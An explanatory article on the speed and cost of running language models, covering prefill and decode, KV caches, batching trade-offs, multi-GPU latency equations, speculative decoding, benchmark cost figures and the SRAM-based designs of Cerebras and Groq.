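# Specialised chips for running language models: speed, cost and capability

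## What does it mean to run a language model fast or cheaply?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It consists mainly of parameters, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Training happens once per model and can take weeks. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, happens every time someone sends it a question, and it has become a large expense. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimated that the cumulative cost of inference is comparable to the cost of training, and in some cases higher.

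Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that were first used to draw images on screens but also suit the matrix multiplications inside a language model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of all revenue from AI processors. But several companies now build inference chips, which are designed mainly or only to run finished models. Some are designed to return answers faster, some to make each answer cheaper, and a few to do both. A chip can be very good at one of these and poor at the other because of how a model produces an answer.

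### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. When a user pastes in a 5,000-token contract and asks for a summary, the chip begins with prefill, the phase in which it processes the whole prompt. It can process all 5,000 tokens at once because they are all available from the start. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs.

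Prefill ends when the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and the software picks one as the first token of the answer. The model writes the rest in the next phase, called decode. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The model can't skip ahead, because the probabilities for the tenth token depend on which token came ninth. If the summary so far reads "The tenant must", the next word might be "pay" or "not", and the rest of the summary depends on which one is picked.

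A summary of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 runs through the model, one after another. (Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single step, reduces the number of runs, but later tokens still depend on earlier ones.) On each run the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again, and if it is serving only one user, it does this to produce a single token. The arithmetic for one token takes so little time that the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle, waiting for data. This is why Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call decode "memory bound". They add that GPUs, which were also designed for training, suit prefill much better than decode.

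Besides parameters, the chip must fetch intermediate results called keys and values, which the model uses to compare each new token with every earlier one. The chip stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Prefill fills the cache with entries for the prompt. Decode adds one entry per token and reads the entire cache each time.

Patel and Singh give the size of the cache, in bytes, as

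2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the first 2 stands for one key and one value, and a "head" is one of the parallel units that make the comparison. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, at 2 bytes each. That comes to about 131 kilobytes for every token of text. A conversation of 4,000 tokens takes up half a gigabyte. At 128,000 tokens the cache reaches 17.2 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes of the model itself. The older Llama 2 7B, which has four times as many key-value heads, would need 68.7 gigabytes at that length. Model designers have since found several ways to shrink the cache, and Patel and Singh see hardware as the driving reason.

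### Speed per user, throughput and cost

The first of two delays a user notices is the time to first token, which runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of the answer. It includes network delay, any queue at the provider and prefill, and it grows with the length of the prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off, the research group Epoch AI measured about 1.3 seconds for a prompt of 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds for one of 850,000.

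After that, the relevant measure is speed per user, often called interactivity in benchmarks, which is the number of output tokens per second that one request receives. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its highest reasoning setting, at about 54 tokens per second in September 2026.

A speed of 54 tokens per second is already faster than most people read, but users may pay for more because much of what current models write is not for reading. A reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens of working before the first word of its answer, and at that speed 10,000 tokens take about three minutes. An agent, a model that carries out a task through many steps such as searching files or running code, has to finish each step before starting the next, so the delays add up.

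The company that runs the chip is concerned with throughput, the total number of tokens per second delivered to all users, per chip or per unit of electrical power. Companies usually raise throughput by serving many requests in the same step, as a batch, so that the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them for every request in the batch. But imec's *What is your GPU* notes that each user still needs a separate KV cache, and that reading these caches becomes the bottleneck when there are many users or long texts.

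A larger batch can raise a chip's total throughput while slowing the output each user receives. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chip costs $3.60 an hour to run and its operator can choose between two batch sizes. Each step generates one token for every request in the batch. Steps take longer with the larger batch because the chip has more arithmetic to do and more caches to read.

| | Batch of 100 requests | Batch of 2 requests |
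|---|---|---|
| Time for one step | 50 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Speed per user | 20 tokens per second | 200 tokens per second |
| Throughput of the chip | 2,000 tokens per second | 400 tokens per second |
| Time to write a 500-token summary | 25 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.50 | $2.50 |

With the large batch, the chip produces five times as many tokens, but each user waits ten times as long. A reader who looked only at throughput would mistake the slower setting for the faster one. The large batch also makes each token cheaper, because the chip's hourly cost is the same in both columns and is spread over more tokens.

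*InferenceX Articles* (2026), by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, compare the choice between high throughput and high speed per user to that between a bus and a race car. In one configuration the firm tested, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the throughput of each GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. The size of the trade-off depends on the model and the hardware.

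Providers can set prices far from their costs, but their price lists are consistent with the two phases of running a model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported launch prices for GPT-6 Astra of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Input goes through prefill, many tokens at a time, while output is generated one token at a time. Input that the provider has already processed and cached is priced 90% lower than new input.

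Even with these discounts, a long context can make up most of a request's cost. In an example from Epoch AI, a request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 100,000 tokens of cached text, 1,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 8 cents, of which 5 cents is for the cached text and 2.5 cents is for the answer. An agent that sends its whole history with every step incurs the charge for cached text each time.

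### Where the parameters sit

Decode consists largely of fetching data, so a chip's memory matters at least as much as its arithmetic. The important properties of memory are capacity, which is how much data it holds, and bandwidth, which is how much data the processor can read from it per second.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, lists 288 gigabytes of it for its current Rubin GPU, with a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. SRAM is memory on the processor itself, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip that relies on SRAM, has 500 megabytes with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA, which also sells that chip. The LPU therefore reads data about eight times faster than the GPU, but its memory is almost 600 times smaller. Reading the entire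 memory once would take about 3 microseconds on the LPU and 15 milliseconds on the GPU.

At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on one Rubin GPU with room left for KV caches, but the parameters alone would fill 280 Groq 3 chips.

SRAM takes up a lot of silicon per byte, which limits how much of it designers can put on a chip. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, describe the extreme case, a Cerebras chip as large as a whole silicon wafer. SRAM covers half of its area and holds 44 gigabytes, not much more than the 36 gigabytes of a single HBM stack. But Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per gigabyte rose by about a third from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary computer memory became cheaper over a similar period. Reading data from outside the processor also takes far more energy than reading from SRAM or doing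 the arithmetic, so a chip that moves less data can save power as well as time.

Developers can also change the model so that the chip has less data to fetch. Almost every comparison of chips involves two methods of doing this.

Quantisation means storing each parameter in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This reduces both the memory the model occupies and the data the chip moves for each token. Patel and Singh report that good methods can use as few as three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, though rounding always risks reducing quality.

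A mixture-of-experts model keeps many of its parameters in separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of these blocks for each token. Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters, of which 12.9 billion are active for each token. The chip needs to read only the active parameters to produce a token, but all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

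### From flexible to fixed hardware

Processors for language models differ in how much a buyer can change after the purchase. GPUs are the most flexible. They can train models as well as run them, and Walia (2026) notes in *Beyond GPUs* that an operator can load a new model and start serving it without first translating it for the chip. Walia works for a company that rents out GPUs, but the point is not in dispute.

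Programmable inference chips with HBM keep the large memory of a GPU but give up some of its generality. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is one of them. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports tests with three quite different models, two of them from other developers. None of the three was part of the original plan for the chip, and OpenAI's engineers, with much help from AI, needed up to two months to make them run well. Every new family of models needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a particular chip. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium fall between this group and GPUs, since companies also use them for training.

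Programmable inference chips that rely on SRAM, such as those made by Groq and Cerebras, are even more specialised. On Groq's chips, software sets the timing of every operation before any request arrives. This makes the speed very predictable, but it also makes it harder to adapt when the number of users changes sharply. Like the less specialised chips, these need new software to run a new model, but the chip itself can stay the same.

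Unlike other chips, a hardwired chip can run only one model, because its circuits contain that model's parameters. The startup Taalas has built one for Llama 3.1 8B that delivers close to 17,000 tokens per second. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the model as cast into the chip rather than running on it as software. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), users can still change how much text the model takes into account and attach small sets of extra parameters to adjust its behaviour.

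All of these chips except GPUs are commonly called "application-specific integrated circuits", or ASICs, but the term is confusing. Patel and Singh use it for the chips of Google, Amazon, Groq and Cerebras. Xie and colleagues use it for the TPU and Trainium, but call Groq's and Cerebras's chips "SRAM machines". Ma and Patterson even use it for the processor at the centre of a GPU. Walia's term "fixed-function accelerator" is no clearer, because it covers chips that run any model their software supports. Readers can therefore tell little from a report that a company has built an ASIC for language models about how many models the chip can run, though most such chips can run many.

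### Speed, cost and capability

Besides speed per user and cost per token, operators must consider the model's capability, meaning how well it does the tasks people give it. Running a strong model on a given GPU is cheap but slow with large batches, and faster but more expensive with small ones. Switching to a smaller model can make answers both faster and cheaper, usually at some loss of capability. NVIDIA writes of earlier hardware that "You couldn't have all three", and claims that the new systems it sells remove this limit. Each kind of chip can therefore be judged by which two of speed, cost and capability it improves together, and what happens to the third.

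## What limits the speed of a GPU, and what does extra speed cost?

At each decode step, a GPU reads the model's parameters from memory and does arithmetic with them. If several GPUs share a model, they also have to exchange results. Erdil modelled these three tasks with equations that give the highest speed per user a GPU can reach at each cost per token. The simplest version covers one GPU, short texts and a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

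### One GPU

Suppose a model has N parameters of p bytes each, and the GPU can read B bytes from memory per second. Reading the whole model takes p·N/B seconds. Each token also needs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. With b requests in the batch, a GPU that performs C operations per second needs 2·N·b/C seconds for the arithmetic. The GPU can calculate with one part of the model while it fetches the next, so only the longer of the two times counts:

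time per token = the larger of p·N/B and 2·N·b/C

The H100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2022, reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each takes up 70 gigabytes, all of which the GPU must read to generate each token. That takes about 21 milliseconds, so a user can receive at most about 47 tokens per second, even with no one else using the chip. The H100 can perform up to 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic for one request takes only 0.07 milliseconds per token. The chip could serve about 300 requests at once before the arithmetic took as long as the reading.

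That number is the best batch size, b*. Setting the two times equal gives

b* = p·C/(2·B)

N cancels out, so the best batch size for a dense model depends on the chip and the number format but not on the model's size. The table applies the equations to the 70-billion-parameter model, assuming, as Erdil does, that an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

| Requests in the batch | Time per token | Speed per user | Throughput of the GPU | Cost per million tokens |
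|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 47 tokens/s | 47 tokens/s | $11.80 |
| 30 | 21 ms | 47 tokens/s | 1,400 tokens/s | $0.39 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 47 tokens/s | 14,100 tokens/s | $0.04 |
| 600 | 42 ms | 24 tokens/s | 14,300 tokens/s | $0.04 |

In this idealised case, an operator with enough users would always choose a batch of about 300, because a smaller one makes tokens more expensive without making them faster, and a larger one makes them slower without making them noticeably cheaper. There is no trade-off between speed and cost until the calculation includes KV caches, mixture-of-experts models and groups of GPUs.

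The caches are a problem even for short texts. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model leaves 10 gigabytes of that for 300 caches, or about 33 megabytes each. Even the much smaller Llama 3 8B has a cache that large after about 250 tokens. *token economics* (2026) explains that the time for reading caches grows with the number of requests, while the time for reading parameters is the same for any batch. Small batches therefore give each user somewhat more speed, but the time per token can't fall below the time it takes to read the parameters.

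With long texts, the caches can account for most of the data the GPUs read. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes of cache per token of text, so at 100,000 tokens the GPUs read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token they write. The parameters take up 244 gigabytes, which is less than the combined cache of seven such requests. Larger batches don't reduce the cache reads per output token, because each request has its own cache. Erdil puts the cost of the cache reads alone at $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which was designed to have a compact cache, stores about a sixth as much cache per token of text.

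Mixture-of-experts models complicate the picture in another way. A single request needs only the active parameters, but a large batch needs nearly all the experts. If each token uses one expert in s, and requests choose their experts independently, a batch of b requests needs on average this share of them:

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

DeepSeek R1 uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer, so s is 32, and the formula gives 64% of experts in use for a batch of 32. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) profiled the model in *InferenceX v2* and found about 50 to 60% in use at that batch size. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be much faster in a small batch than in a large one, although the large batch still saves arithmetic.

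### Several GPUs

To go faster than 47 tokens per second, an operator can split the model across several GPUs. Each GPU reads only its own share of the parameters, so with G GPUs the reading takes 1/G of the time. But each GPU then has only part of the result of every matrix multiplication, and the GPUs have to combine their parts before the next multiplication can start. A standard layer has four such multiplications in a row, so it needs four exchanges.

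Each exchange takes several hops from one GPU to another. Engineers cut the matrices along both rows and columns, so only about √G of the GPUs take part in any one exchange. If they pass data around a ring, it takes 2(√G − 1) hops. Erdil assumes a delay t of about one microsecond per hop. For a model with L layers and the best batch size, the time per token becomes

time per token = 4·L·2t·(√G − 1) + p·N/(G·B)

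The first term rises with the number of GPUs and the second one falls. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, the formula gives these times on H100s:

| GPUs | Reading parameters | Waiting for exchanges | Total per token | Speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 21.5 ms | 47 tokens/s |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 tokens/s |
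| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 tokens/s |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 tokens/s |

The fastest setup has 26 GPUs, because each further GPU adds more delay than it saves in reading. Larger models can make use of more GPUs but are slower. By the same formula, Llama 3 8B reaches its maximum speed of 966 tokens per second with 11 GPUs, while PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reaches its maximum of 86 with 79 GPUs.

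Without the delays, extra speed would be fairly cheap. Erdil cites Jacob Steinhardt's argument that eight times as many GPUs could generate text four times as fast for only twice the cost per token, and that an operator could repeat this indefinitely. Even with the delays, by the simple formula, the fastest setup costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

Erdil considers that factor of three unrealistic because it would require links between GPUs that can carry any amount of data at once. In practice, the exchanges take longer as the batch grows. For a large model on an eight-GPU H100 server, a batch of 100 requests per GPU can add about 16 microseconds to each exchange, and each token requires hundreds of exchanges. Operators who want high speed must therefore shrink the batch below its best size, and the cost per token rises much more steeply.

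### Layers, memory and model size

When the best number of GPUs is large, the minimum time per token is approximately

3 × (4·L·t)^(2/3) × (p·N/B)^(1/3)

Speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth shortens the time per token by about 20%, while halving the delay per hop shortens it by about 37%. Erdil's comparison with Groq's chips fits this. Each chip had up to 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100, which implies a speedup of up to about 2.9 times, the cube root of 24. In data from 2024, Groq was two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using NVIDIA hardware.

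Quantisation has the same limited effect on speed as extra bandwidth, since halving the bytes per parameter is equivalent to doubling the bandwidth. Erdil worked out an efficient setup for Llama 3 70B at each precision, using fuller equations that include network bandwidth and other overheads. Quantisation lowered the cost more than it raised the speed: going from 16 to 4 bits per parameter cut the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens and raised the speed from 83 to 122 tokens per second.

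The formula also shows why depth slows a model more than width does. The number of parameters is proportional to the number of layers and to the square of their width, so the time per token is proportional to the number of layers × width^(2/3). Doubling the number of layers doubles the time, because each layer runs only after the one before it and adds four more exchanges. Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters but adds only 59% to the time, because more GPUs can share the larger matrices.

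Developers usually make larger models both deeper and wider. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of parameters, as it roughly did in one well-known family of dense models, then under the formula the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For example, a dense model four times as large takes twice as long per token.

The best check on the square-root rule comes from measurements that Google researchers published in 2022. Their lowest times per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Starting from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil also started from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the fastest speed on NVIDIA hardware in 2024. From that speed, the rule predicts 135 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion parameters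 and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both predictions were consistent with leading providers' speeds at the time; one served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second. Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement, since the derivation leaves out several effects that seem to roughly cancel.

The absolute speeds in these examples are for the H100, and newer GPUs are faster. Their advantage depends on the speed per user at which they are compared. Patel and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 on the H100 and on the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from NVIDIA's next generation. At 116 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the rack had up to 100 times the throughput of an H100, partly because it used 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers. Per dollar, the new generation's advantage ranged from about 10 times at 40 tokens per second to 65 times at 116. The range is probably this wide because 116 tokens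 per second is close to the H100's limit, where it can serve only very small batches.

### Speculative decoding

The equations so far apply when the model runs once for every token. In speculative decoding, a small model first drafts several tokens, say five, one after another. The large model then processes all five together in one run, as in prefill, and calculates a probability for each.

The software goes through the draft from the start and keeps or rejects each token. If the large model gives a token at least as high a probability as the small model did, the software always keeps it. If the large model's probability is half the small model's, the software keeps the token half the time. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token from a corrected version of the large model's probabilities. The correction gives the final text exactly the same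 probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so the method does not reduce quality.

The method saves time because checking five tokens is similar to serving five requests in a batch: a GPU running a dense model reads the parameters once and uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle. If the software keeps each drafted token with probability α, and the small model drafts k tokens per round, a round produces on average

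(1 − α^k)/(1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and k = 5 that is about 3.4. Suppose the large model takes 20 milliseconds per run and the small one 2. A round then takes 30 milliseconds, or 9 per token, which is more than twice as fast as the large model alone.

Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. With Llama 3 8B as the drafting model and a rate of 0.8, the calculated speed of Llama 3 70B rises from 69 to 95 tokens per second at nearly the same cost. For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculated speed doubles from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and the cost rises by about 12%. The larger model gains more because the drafting model is faster relative to it.

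Some newer models have extra components that draft tokens, so they don't need a separate small model. This is called multi-token prediction. In *InferenceMAX*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) found that it increased DeepSeek R1's throughput to as much as two to three times the original, at the same speed per user. The effect can be much larger at higher speeds. Patel and colleagues found that on GB300 GPUs at 150 tokens per second per user, it cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens.

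The gain from speculative decoding shrinks in large batches, because the GPU has less spare computing capacity. It can also shrink for mixture-of-experts models, because the drafted tokens may need different experts, which means the GPU has to read more parameters.

### The measured price of speed

SemiAnalysis's benchmark, InferenceX, measures the trade-off directly. In its standard tests, a program sends random text to a server and keeps a fixed number of requests running at once. Prompts and answers have set lengths, such as 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out. Repeating the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests and different ways of splitting the model across GPUs gives a curve of throughput against speed per user. Because the text is random, the server can't reuse earlier work, so these tests leave out the savings from cached prompts. According to *About InferenceX*, the benchmark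 now also replays the pattern of recorded coding-agent sessions, and it covers chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and OpenAI.

Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, reported the steep example in the previous section, in which the throughput of each GPU fell from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives the formula for turning such figures into costs:

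cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a GPU × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × throughput per GPU)

At $2 an hour, this comes to $0.09 at the slow end and $2.78 at the fast end. These are probably not costs per output token, because the throughput very likely includes input tokens. In another result from the same article, a single request runs at 340 tokens per second on eight GPUs, so it can produce at most 43 output tokens per second per GPU, yet SemiAnalysis gives a total of 160. The cost per output token would be higher by a factor that depends on the length of the prompts.

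| | 25 tokens/s per user | 260 tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput per GPU | 5,900 tokens/s | 200 tokens/s |
| Cost per million tokens, input and output together | $0.09 | $2.78 |
| Cost per million output tokens, if prompts are as long as answers | $0.19 | $5.56 |
| Cost per million output tokens, if prompts are eight times as long | $0.85 | $25.00 |

The last two rows assign the whole cost of a request to its output. In each row, a tenfold increase in speed makes tokens about 30 times as expensive.

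The cost of each token also depends on the GPU's hourly price. *The Economics of LLM Inference* compared prices for an H100 in February 2026 and found $6.88 an hour on demand from Amazon, against little more than $1 with a three-year reservation. That difference changes the cost of every token by a factor of six, but it doesn't change how much fast tokens cost relative to slow ones.

Smaller increases in speed can be expensive too. For DeepSeek R1 on B200 GPUs, Patel and colleagues put the cost per million output tokens at $0.56 at 50 tokens per second per user and around $4 at 125, which is about seven times the cost for 2.5 times the speed.

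Cost doesn't rise evenly with speed. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists results for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, on B300 GPUs in the coding-agent test. Going from 100 to 150 tokens per second per user doubled the cost from $0.15 to $0.30 per million tokens, but going from 150 to 200 added only $0.01.

### Why GPUs fall short of their memory bandwidth

Shan and colleagues calculated how fast GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai, would run if memory bandwidth were the only limit. At 4 bits per parameter, the GPUs must read about 21 gigabytes for each token of a single request. A server with eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, which would allow 3,047 tokens per second without speculative decoding. With conventional software, the best InferenceX result for the model on short prompts was 256 tokens per second, less than a tenth of that limit.

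Most of the gap comes from delays between kernels, the small programs that conventional software runs one after another, thousands in all. The GPU has to set up each kernel, wait for all its parts to finish, and write the intermediate results to HBM so that the next kernel can read them. These pauses take up most of the time when the GPU handles a single request, but they hardly matter with a large batch because each kernel has so much more work to do.

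A rough calculation with Erdil's figures for the H100 shows how fixed delays limit speed. At 3,047 tokens per second, the GPUs have 0.33 milliseconds for each token. In that time, a model with 80 layers and four exchanges per layer must complete 320 rounds of multiplication and exchange, which leaves about one microsecond per round. But launching a kernel takes about 4 microseconds, and each exchange has a fixed delay of about 6.8 microseconds before any data moves. These delays total 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would limit the speed to about 290 tokens per second even if reading the memory took no time.

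New hardware has helped less with these delays than with bandwidth. Shan and colleagues note that GPU memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation, while the delay before data starts to arrive from memory has not improved. Faster links between GPUs also help less as the speed per user rises. Patel and colleagues compared B200 GPUs in servers of eight with the GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 similar GPUs through fast links. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the NVL72 produced almost three times as many tokens as each one in the smaller servers. At 130 tokens per second, this advantage had nearly disappeared because the batches were so small that even the slower links had capacity to spare.

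Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the size of these losses from 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. The measured speeds best matched GPUs that achieved 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth, and lost another 5 milliseconds at every step regardless of batch size. For a GB200 rack with large batches, these corrections lowered the estimated throughput by a little over a third, from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

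At small batch sizes the loss is much greater. At the full stated bandwidth, reading all the parameters of such a model would take the rack 0.9 milliseconds per step. At 30% of that bandwidth it takes 2.9 milliseconds, and the fixed delay brings the total to about 8 milliseconds. The rack therefore runs about 127 steps per second instead of more than 1,100. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens per step, but the fixed delay still takes up most of each step, and more memory bandwidth would not shorten it. Software can remove some of the delay, as the TileRT program has done on B200s, and the makers of specialised chips try to design hardware that avoids it.

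## How do chips that hold the model in on-chip memory become so fast, and what do they give up?

Cerebras and Groq avoid slow reads from HBM by keeping a model's parameters in SRAM. SRAM takes up a lot of space per byte, so a large model needs a lot of silicon. Cerebras uses one enormous chip, and Groq uses hundreds of small, synchronised ones.

### A chip the size of a wafer

Chip factories print circuits on silicon wafers. Their equipment can expose only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, so they normally print many separate chips and cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece. Its WSE-3 is a grid of 84 identical blocks, and wires cross the strips where a saw would otherwise cut. The chip has 900,000 small processors, called cores, and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, or about 49 kilobytes beside each core.

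When all the cores read their own SRAM at once, the total bandwidth is 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) per second. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, says in *The Inference Shift* (2026) that the H100 GPU has nearly twice as much memory as the wafer, but the wafer reads its memory about 6,000 times faster. Keeping data on the wafer also saves energy. According to *WaferLLM* (2025), moving one bit between blocks on a wafer takes tenths of a picojoule, compared with tens of picojoules between separate chips on a circuit board.

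Every wafer has some defects, and Cerebras can't throw away the bad parts as other chipmakers do. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras prints 970,000 cores, uses 900,000, and changes the upper wiring for each batch of wafers to route around the faulty cores. This makes nearly every wafer usable, but the custom wiring adds to the price. The special power supply and cooling for a chip that draws 25 kilowatts also raise the price.

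Cerebras gives each layer of a model its own part of the hardware. The parameters stay in place, and only the activations, the intermediate results for the current token, move from one layer's cores to the next. While one user's token is in layer 12, another user's can be in layer 11. James Wang, Cerebras's director of product marketing, compared this to a queue for bagels in an interview with VentureBeat (2026).

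### What limits speed when bandwidth doesn't

The best batch size, b* = p·C/(2·B), is much smaller for the wafer than for a GPU. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second for the WSE-3, but the chip reaches that rate only if it can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Xie and colleagues calculate a rate of 15,600 trillion without skipping. At that rate and with 2 bytes per parameter, b* is 0.74, compared with about 300 for the H100 example in the previous section. Because b* is below one, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters even for a single request, so memory bandwidth is no longer the limit.

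Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and Cerebras has served it on four wafers. Each layer has its own cores and needs the output of the layer before it, so only one layer's cores can work on a given token at a time. If a wafer holds 20 of the model's 80 layers in equal regions, only a twentieth of its cores work on the token at once. Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic then both take 20 times as long as they would if every core could work on it together, in which case the arithmetic would take 9 microseconds per token. Each transfer between wafers adds about 5 microseconds.

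| Time per token, Llama 3 70B on four wafers | All cores at once | One layer's cores at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading parameters | 6.7 µs | 133 µs |
| Arithmetic | 9 µs | 180 µs |
| Four transfers between wafers | 20 µs | 20 µs |
| Total, if reading and arithmetic overlap | 29 µs | 200 µs |
| Speed per user | 34,500 tokens/s | 5,000 tokens/s |

Spreading every layer over a whole wafer would not achieve the speed in the middle column, because the cores would have to combine their results over long distances. According to SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute*, one of the main difficulties for programmers is that the time a core needs to fetch data depends heavily on how far away the data is. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) assume 0.8 microseconds for each exchange across a wafer and three exchanges per layer. For 80 layers that comes to 192 microseconds, which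 would bring the speed back down to about 4,500 tokens per second.

Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA modelled several kinds of hardware. In all of them, once memory was fast enough, extra bandwidth was wasted unless exchanges between chips took about a microsecond or less. They concluded that hardware can easily reach 2,000 tokens per second per user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms.

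### Groq's timetable

Groq calls its processor a language processing unit, or LPU. The first version has 230 megabytes of SRAM per chip, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each would fill 305 of these chips, so the chips have to exchange results constantly, and any delay slows every token.

Most processors make many decisions while they run, such as which data to keep nearby and which transfer goes first on a busy link. These decisions take time and make it impossible to know exactly when an operation will finish. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that Groq removed the hardware that makes these decisions. Instead, the compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, makes them all beforehand and assigns every operation to a particular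 clock cycle.

The chip's layout makes this easier. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes it as a row of strips, each with one job: matrix multiplication, simpler arithmetic, memory, or rearranging data. Data moves across the strips, as on an assembly line, while instructions move along them.

The timetable also covers the links between chips. In many other systems, one chip sends a request for data, another confirms that the data is available, and the transfer may then have to wait for a free link. With small batches, these steps can take longer than sending the data. According to NVIDIA, a chip in the newest Groq system sends each piece of data on the clock cycle when it is ready, and the receiving chip uses it on the cycle when it arrives. During a matrix multiplication, a chip can send 320 columns of the result while it calculates the next 320.

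A fixed timetable suits work that is the same for every token, such as multiplying by parameters. It suits KV caches less well, because they differ in length between requests and grow with every token.

### Groq chips beside GPUs

On 24 December 2025, NVIDIA and Groq announced a non-exclusive licence for Groq's technology. Groq said that its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would move to NVIDIA, and that Groq would continue as an independent company. Most reports put the price at $20 billion. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports a lower figure from NVIDIA's annual filing, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. Patel and colleagues consider the deal an acquisition in all but legal form. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to NVIDIA that the deal seemed designed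 to avoid antitrust review.

The first product of the deal is the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs with 128 gigabytes of SRAM and a combined bandwidth of 40 petabytes per second. NVIDIA announced on 24 August 2026 that the rack was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt it. NVIDIA sells it as an addition to the Vera Rubin NVL72, its rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, and describes three ways to divide the work:

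| Arrangement | Rubin GPUs | Groq 3 LPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Split by phase | Prefill | All of decode |
| Split within each layer | Prefill, plus attention during decode | Feed-forward part during decode |
| Speculative decoding | Large model, which checks the draft | Small model, which writes the draft |

The second arrangement relies on each layer of a language model having two parts. The attention part compares the new token with earlier ones, so it needs the KV cache. The feed-forward part, which contains the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, needs only parameters and the token's current activations. GPUs suit the attention part because they have room for large caches and handle requests of different lengths well. LPUs suit the feed-forward part because they can read its parameters very quickly on a fixed schedule.

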